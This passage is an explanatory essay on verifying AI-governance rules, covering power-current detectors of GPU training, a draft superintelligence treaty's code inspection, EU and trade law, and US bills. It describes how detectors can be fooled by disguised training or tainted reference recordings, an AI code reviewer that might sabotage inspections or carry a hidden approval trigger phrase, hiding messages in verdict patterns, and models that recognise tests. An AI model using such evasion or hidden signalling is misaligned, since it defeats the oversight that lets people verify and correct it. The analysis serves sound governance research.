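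All of this depends on the readings being genuine. They reach the monitor through software that the chip's operator may control, and Rahman and Tajdari say that real use would need hardware to protect the readings. A chip-level check has failed before. In 2021 Nvidia began using built-in software, similar to what Shavit proposes, to limit how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, and by 2022 miners had defeated the limiter.

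In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by identifying a chip's work from the electric current it drew. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. The detector distinguished between training, answering requests and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not learned from. Training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the weights.

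Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They tested the detector on each disguise after leaving that disguise out of its examples. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of them but only 48–88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised the last figure to at least 98%, but they had designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may not help against other disguises. Disguising the training also slowed it by 28–69%, depending on the method and the model. At 69%, a developer would need more than three times as long.

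### A detector that knows only permitted work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a detector only on recordings of the current a chip draws during permitted work. The detector raised an alarm when the current looked unfamiliar, so nobody had to predict how a developer would disguise training. The permitted work was a language model generating text or reading prompts, plus periods when the chip was idle. Kimpson used one H200 and a model with 168 million weights, and recorded 23.4 hours of current.

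On the test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among the text generation. The detector caught all 188 episodes that counted, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the training began, presumably left over from the previous episode.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none in the other 28 minutes, when the model was generating text, though such a short test can't rule out a true rate of about six an hour.

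The detector's reliability depends on the recordings of permitted work it learns from. When Kimpson left idle periods out of them, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice. In another test, Kimpson used idle periods to help set the alarm threshold but left them out of the recordings the detector learned from. The detector then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so from outside it looked as if it was working. Recordings that include training can have the same effect, and the developer controls the chip while the inspectors make them. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later run some known training to check that the alarm still goes off.

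### What a power signal can show

The first two detectors indicate whether a chip is training a model. Kimpson's detector indicates only that the chip is doing something undeclared. It signalled an alarm 99.8% of the time during ordinary work unrelated to AI, and it also reacted to a program that ran the steps of training but discarded every update.

That would be enough for some rules. A treaty might let a data centre answer users' requests but not train, and inspectors could enforce this without seeing any code. If the rule limits training compute, the signals could also show how many chips were training and for how long.

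None of the three studies examined what a model was learning. The harmful fine-tuning jobs that Domingues and colleagues ran probably used almost exactly as much power as their harmless controls, since only the data differed. A company with permission to train a customer-service chatbot could train a model to break into computers, and a power sensor would show only that it was training a model. The sensor also couldn't show whether an experiment was testing a forbidden new method, or why anyone was running it. To enforce rules about what a model is taught, which methods are tested, or why, inspectors need the code and the data, plus some way to confirm that the chips are running that code on that data.

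### What larger trials would have to show

A data centre may have tens of thousands of chips, so a false alarm rate that is tolerable on one chip can become unmanageable across all of them. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. For those 10,000 chips to produce only one a day, each would have to average 240,000 hours between false alarms. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 720,000 chip-hours of permitted work without a false alarm, which is a month on 1,000 chips.

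Inspectors might not need such a low false-alarm rate for each chip. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step, so inspectors could wait until many alarms went off together. But a new product or a software update could also change the behaviour of thousands of chips at once. A trial would have to measure how often that happens, with many models, real users and several months of ordinary changes. In one of Kimpson's checks, a reference recorded in about four minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

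The trial would also have to establish how many sensors are enough. One per chip would mean making and installing millions. One per server rack would be far cheaper, but none of these studies tested whether a sensor shared by many chips can still pick out the few that are training.

A separate team should try to hide training from the detector, with full knowledge of how it works and time to adapt to it. Kimpson's disguises were fixed and didn't include the one that had worked best in the two earlier studies. The team should be scored on how much training it completes before anyone notices. A detector that catches training in only half of all five-second recordings would still expose a month-long run within a minute or so if its misses were random. But if a disguise works every time on a particular model, the same detector might never expose the run.

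The most useful trial of code inspection would test whether inspectors can tell nearly identical programs apart. Inspectors would approve one training program, and the developer would run either that program or a version with one formula changed. The inspectors would then have to identify which one ran, using power readings, network taps, reruns of training intervals, or all three. Power readings alone would probably fail, since Kimpson's detector scored many different kinds of undeclared work almost identically. Rerunning an interval has a better chance, because even a small change to the update rule should alter the weights. The trial would show whether the change in the weights exceeds the hardware noise inspectors have to tolerate.

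## Who could read the code, and which rules would need it

Inspectors need to notice a single changed formula only if a rule forbids the change. Limits on training compute and bans on unregistered data centres don't forbid it, but a restriction on research might. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley published a draft treaty with such restrictions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts work towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which might take decades.

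### Rules about methods

The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, so Olmo 3's main training, at about 1.1 × 10²⁴, would be just over the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and smaller ones don't. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s has to keep its chips in a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to do 10²² operations and about two years to do 10²⁴.

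Scher and the other drafters don't think these limits would last without restrictions on research. If efficiency triples each year, as they assume, then after about two and a half years one H100 could do work that now takes 16, and inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers. The drafters doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable anyway. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, citing an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate.

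The draft therefore restricts research into training methods that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs. It also restricts work on training across scattered sites, on evading the compute limits, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

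Under the draft, code inspectors would mainly review training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Before such a run starts, the government responsible for it must give the treaty's technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then check that the code uses only methods on an "AI Technique Whitelist". Both must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The technical body can also agree in advance to small changes made during the run, inspect partly trained weights and order a pause.

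This whitelist names techniques, and two programs can implement the same technique in completely different code. A chip therefore can't check programs against it by comparing hashes, as it could with the signed programs described earlier. Somebody has to read each program and recognise what it does.

| Rule in the draft | Main evidence of compliance |
|---|---|
| Large groups of chips stay in monitored facilities | Sales records, power use and site visits |
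| No training run exceeds 10²⁴ operations | Chip counts and monitoring of chip use, with the code as a cross-check |
| Runs above 10²² operations use only whitelisted techniques | The training code |
| Nobody does prohibited research | Code at known laboratories; informants and intelligence elsewhere |

The whitelist check would miss many experiments because it applies only above 10²² operations. Around half of the innovations in Barnett's study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than about 10²¹ operations to develop. Somebody could do such work on a few chips at an unmonitored site, where no inspector would read the code.

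### Catching a method when somebody uses it

Scher proposes a partial remedy in the 2026 paper on verification. A secret group might invent a better training method on a small cluster, but it would want a much larger one to train a powerful model with that method. If inspectors monitor all the large clusters, they can review the training code there for methods that are both new and relevant to frontier AI. They would then catch the result of forbidden research they had missed.

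This fails if the group also has a large secret data centre, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for the whole scheme. Even small ones could run AI systems that work through research ideas and write the code for experiments. Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find covert projects.

Automated code review is one of Scher's preferred methods for known laboratories. An AI would review the code, along with experiment logs and research documents. Laboratories could register their research plans in advance, and Scher suggests they might keep a signed record of all their code for later audits. Registration would make review easier, because the AI could compare each experiment with its plan. A laboratory would also struggle to explain an unregistered experiment found in its code as an innocent misunderstanding of the rules.

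Scher admits several gaps. Outside inspectors would struggle to confirm that the right review takes place every time. Developers might trick the AI reviewer, which might also lack the skill to do the job or try to sabotage the inspections. Improvements in training data could be as dangerous as better algorithms, but they are hard to define and detect. Inspectors also can't rely on testing finished models for unexplained gains, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

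Criminal penalties might at least leave the reviewer fewer violations to find. Scher's speculative guess is that they would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. But the people who continued would presumably include those best at hiding their work.

### How exact the definition has to be

A person or AI reading code can't apply words like "significantly" and "dramatically" consistently. It's unclear from the draft whether the 11% saving that Karpathy's agent found would count. An exact version of the rule might forbid any change that requires over 5% less compute than the best whitelisted method to reach a stated loss on a stated dataset, in a run of 10²¹ operations.

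That rule would be clear, but reading the code wouldn't show whether a program broke it. Somebody would have to run the experiment, which the rule is supposed to prevent. The result might also mislead, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale.

With a whitelist, inspectors can check whether a method is on the list instead of judging how well it works. The difficulty is deciding how much detail each entry should give. An entry that just says "Transformer" would leave a developer room to make large improvements, while one that specifies every line would require approval even to fix a harmless bug. A workable entry would probably give a formula for each part of the training method and a permitted range for each setting, so that a reader could check a program against it.

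Some rules can avoid the problem by restricting things that inspectors can measure. Scher gives the example of a rule that limits computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requires the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors could check both parts without understanding the training algorithm. But a low score would not prove that the model lacked the ability, because nobody can yet reliably determine the upper limit of what a model can do.

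No definition will cover every case, so the draft creates a Research Controls division to answer researchers' questions and update the categories. American nuclear secrecy works in a similar way. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it unless officials decide otherwise, so officials have to decide where the boundary lies. An AI reviewer could apply officials' past decisions to new programs, but it would need many of them to learn from.

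### What European law allows

The European Union can already legally demand source code from AI developers. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access to the model by any appropriate technical means, "including source code", and can fine a developer that refuses.

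Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission may ask for a model's weights and for access to the computers that host it, and the Commission's evaluators may get as much access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can appoint outside experts after considering any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain suitable security.

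The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This stops the developer from learning which tests to prepare for, but it also makes it harder to find out whether an evaluator copied something. The superintelligence treaty, by contrast, requires a log of access to sensitive data.

These powers are much narrower than those of a monitor that reads every program before it runs. The Commission has to choose a particular model, consult a board of member states and give its reasons. The Act also doesn't list forbidden training methods, so evaluators would read the code to check what a developer had told them or to understand a risk. They might not have to wait for a model's release, though. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public.

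Martino Lena welcomes this access but doubts it is enough, because companies still partly decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing. An evaluator who can read every line of code might find no record of why the company made those decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such decisions, so that companies would have to disclose them.

### Trade agreements that protect source code

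Some trade agreements limit governments' power to demand source code. The best-known example is Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA). According to the Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026), it forbids governments to require access to source code or algorithms as a condition of selling a product. The article has a narrow exception for specific enforcement proceedings but no general exception for routine oversight.

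The article protects software owned by companies from the other two countries. It would not prevent the United States from inspecting an American laboratory's code, but it could prevent Canada from demanding the same code before letting the laboratory sell its chatbot in Canada. A request about one suspect model, as under the European rules, would be easier to defend than a law requiring every developer to submit every program. A government might also rely on the essential security exception that trade agreements usually contain, though nobody has tested whether it would cover routine code inspection.

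The three countries have been reviewing the agreement in 2026. In *Reinforce, Don't Reopen*, the Washington think tank CSIS argues for reinforcing the digital trade rules, which include the protection for source code. Members of the US Congress warned in a letter (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026) that technology companies were lobbying to strengthen that protection and so escape regulation. The rules had not changed by 18 October, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026).

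### Bills in the US Congress

American lawmakers have mostly proposed testing models rather than reading code. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement | Status |
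|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or public use | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced it on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, with no Republican formally backing it |

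The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had released an outline of the bill two weeks earlier, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and were still asking for comments. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

One part of the SAFE AI Act comes closer to needing code inspection. It would let CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Evaluators could measure capabilities by testing models, and compute by checking chip use. If the limits covered better algorithms, evaluators would probably have to read the code. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. To enforce that, evaluators would have to know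 who or what had written the code and chosen the experiments.

An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to give the government detailed information about a system's training and design. The bill's text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for anyone who deploys an advanced system without complying. The senators were still pressing for a vote in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That month, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Like the draft treaty, a permanent ban would probably need to restrict research as well as compute.

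### An AI inspector that rivals could share

A developer that opens its code to a rival's inspectors may lose its most valuable ideas. Under the draft treaty, Chinese inspectors would read the training code of American companies, and American inspectors would read that of Chinese companies. They would not be allowed to remove data or storage devices, and terabytes of training data would be hard to carry out anyway, but an inspector could remember a better formula for updating the weights. If the inspectors found a forbidden method, two more governments might learn how it worked.

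Scher's AI inspector is meant to prevent this, because people would see only its findings. Two rival governments might use one like this:

1. They agree on a model, its instructions and the rule it will apply, and each keeps a hash of all three.
2. They install the model on a computer in a sealed room with no outside connection, and both guard the room.
3. The developer loads the code, and the computer proves that it is running the agreed model.
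4. The model gives one of a few fixed answers, such as "complies", "novel training method" or "cannot tell".
5. Both governments see the answer, and the computer erases the code.

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to check plutonium from nuclear weapons without revealing secret details of its shape or composition. A barrier inside the equipment let inspectors see only a red or green light. The three parties never put the system into regular use. One difficulty was that inspectors couldn't easily trust equipment that the host country controlled, and the host feared that outside equipment might record its secrets.

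An AI inspector would be harder to trust than a plutonium detector, because nobody can determine everything it will do by reading its weights. Whoever trained it could have taught it to approve any program containing a certain rare phrase. Each government could test the inspector on programs known to be forbidden, but the tests would miss this flaw unless one of those programs happened to contain the phrase. If each government brought its own inspector and a program had to pass both, one government's hidden phrase wouldn't be enough to get a forbidden program approved. But either government could then block the other's programs, and honest developers would face false alarms from two inspectors.

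Even an inspector that gives only yes-or-no answers can leak secrets, if somebody has trained it to hide a message in the pattern of its verdicts. If it flags a share *p* of programs, each verdict can carry at most

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

If 1% of programs are flagged, each verdict can leak about 0.08 bits. A company that submits 1,000 programs a day could lose up to 81 bits a day, or about 3,700 characters of plain text a year, which is enough for several formulas. The governments could prevent most of the leak by asking for one verdict a week on all the company's work, which would carry at most 52 bits a year, or fewer than seven characters. But detection would be slower, and the developer would have to run its programs before getting a verdict.

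False alarms threaten secrecy because a developer whose program is flagged will want to appeal, and a person may have to read the code to decide the case. The inspector therefore has to be accurate to protect secrets as well as to avoid delays. Appeals could go to a small panel whose members agree not to work for any AI developer for several years, although a government could still pressure its own panel members.

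The arrangement also depends on the developer submitting all its code and running the code it submitted. Confirming both would require the kinds of evidence described in the previous section.

### Surveillance and free research

Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these methods for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. The methods include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, lie detectors and sting operations. The draft treaty would also have governments track the employment of researchers in neighbouring fields, and would forbid people to teach or publish prohibited research.

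A ban on publishing would face a serious legal challenge in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case, so the courts never settled whether treating nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created violates the right to free speech. The government also treated encryption software as a military export until 1996, which hindered researchers and companies that wanted to use it for ordinary privacy.

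The proponents would limit inspection in several ways. The draft treaty leaves training below 10²² operations free of oversight, and few individuals own more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher would review code only at organisations likely to do restricted research, and people would read the code only when the automated review found a possible problem. AI systems may also come to do most of the research, and monitoring them raises fewer objections than monitoring people.

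These limits would protect most people at first, but they might not last. If secret research kept reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model, governments would have a reason to lower the thresholds and inspect smaller computers. The drafters want to ban research partly to avoid that. If the ban failed, governments could extend the inspection system to those computers, which would reduce privacy.

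### Who controls the list

The whitelist would give its controllers a lot of power. Under the draft, the technical body can change the list, but any member of the executive council, initially the United States and China, can veto a change. Inspectors from either country can also refuse to approve a training run, and the draft's article on training sets no limit on their reasons. A company in India or France could lose permission to train a legal model because an American or Chinese competitor had more influence over the inspectors.

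The drafters concede that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse but think the present course is more dangerous. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they argue, between one and ten people could gain power that nobody else can challenge. They suggest multilateral controls, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. This comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would see a definite transfer of power to two governments in exchange for protection against a danger they doubt.

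The suggested safeguards could be more specific. The rules could require inspectors to give a written reason for each refusal, and an independent court could hear appeals within a fixed time. Each new entry on the list of restricted research could expire unless the council renewed it. Developers could also have the right to see the rule their program allegedly broke, even if inspectors kept their detection methods secret.

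Military and intelligence data centres might still escape close inspection. The draft treaty allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, since governments would otherwise be unlikely to join. But those sites belong to the organisations best able to run a secret project, and inspectors might see much less of their code than of a university's.
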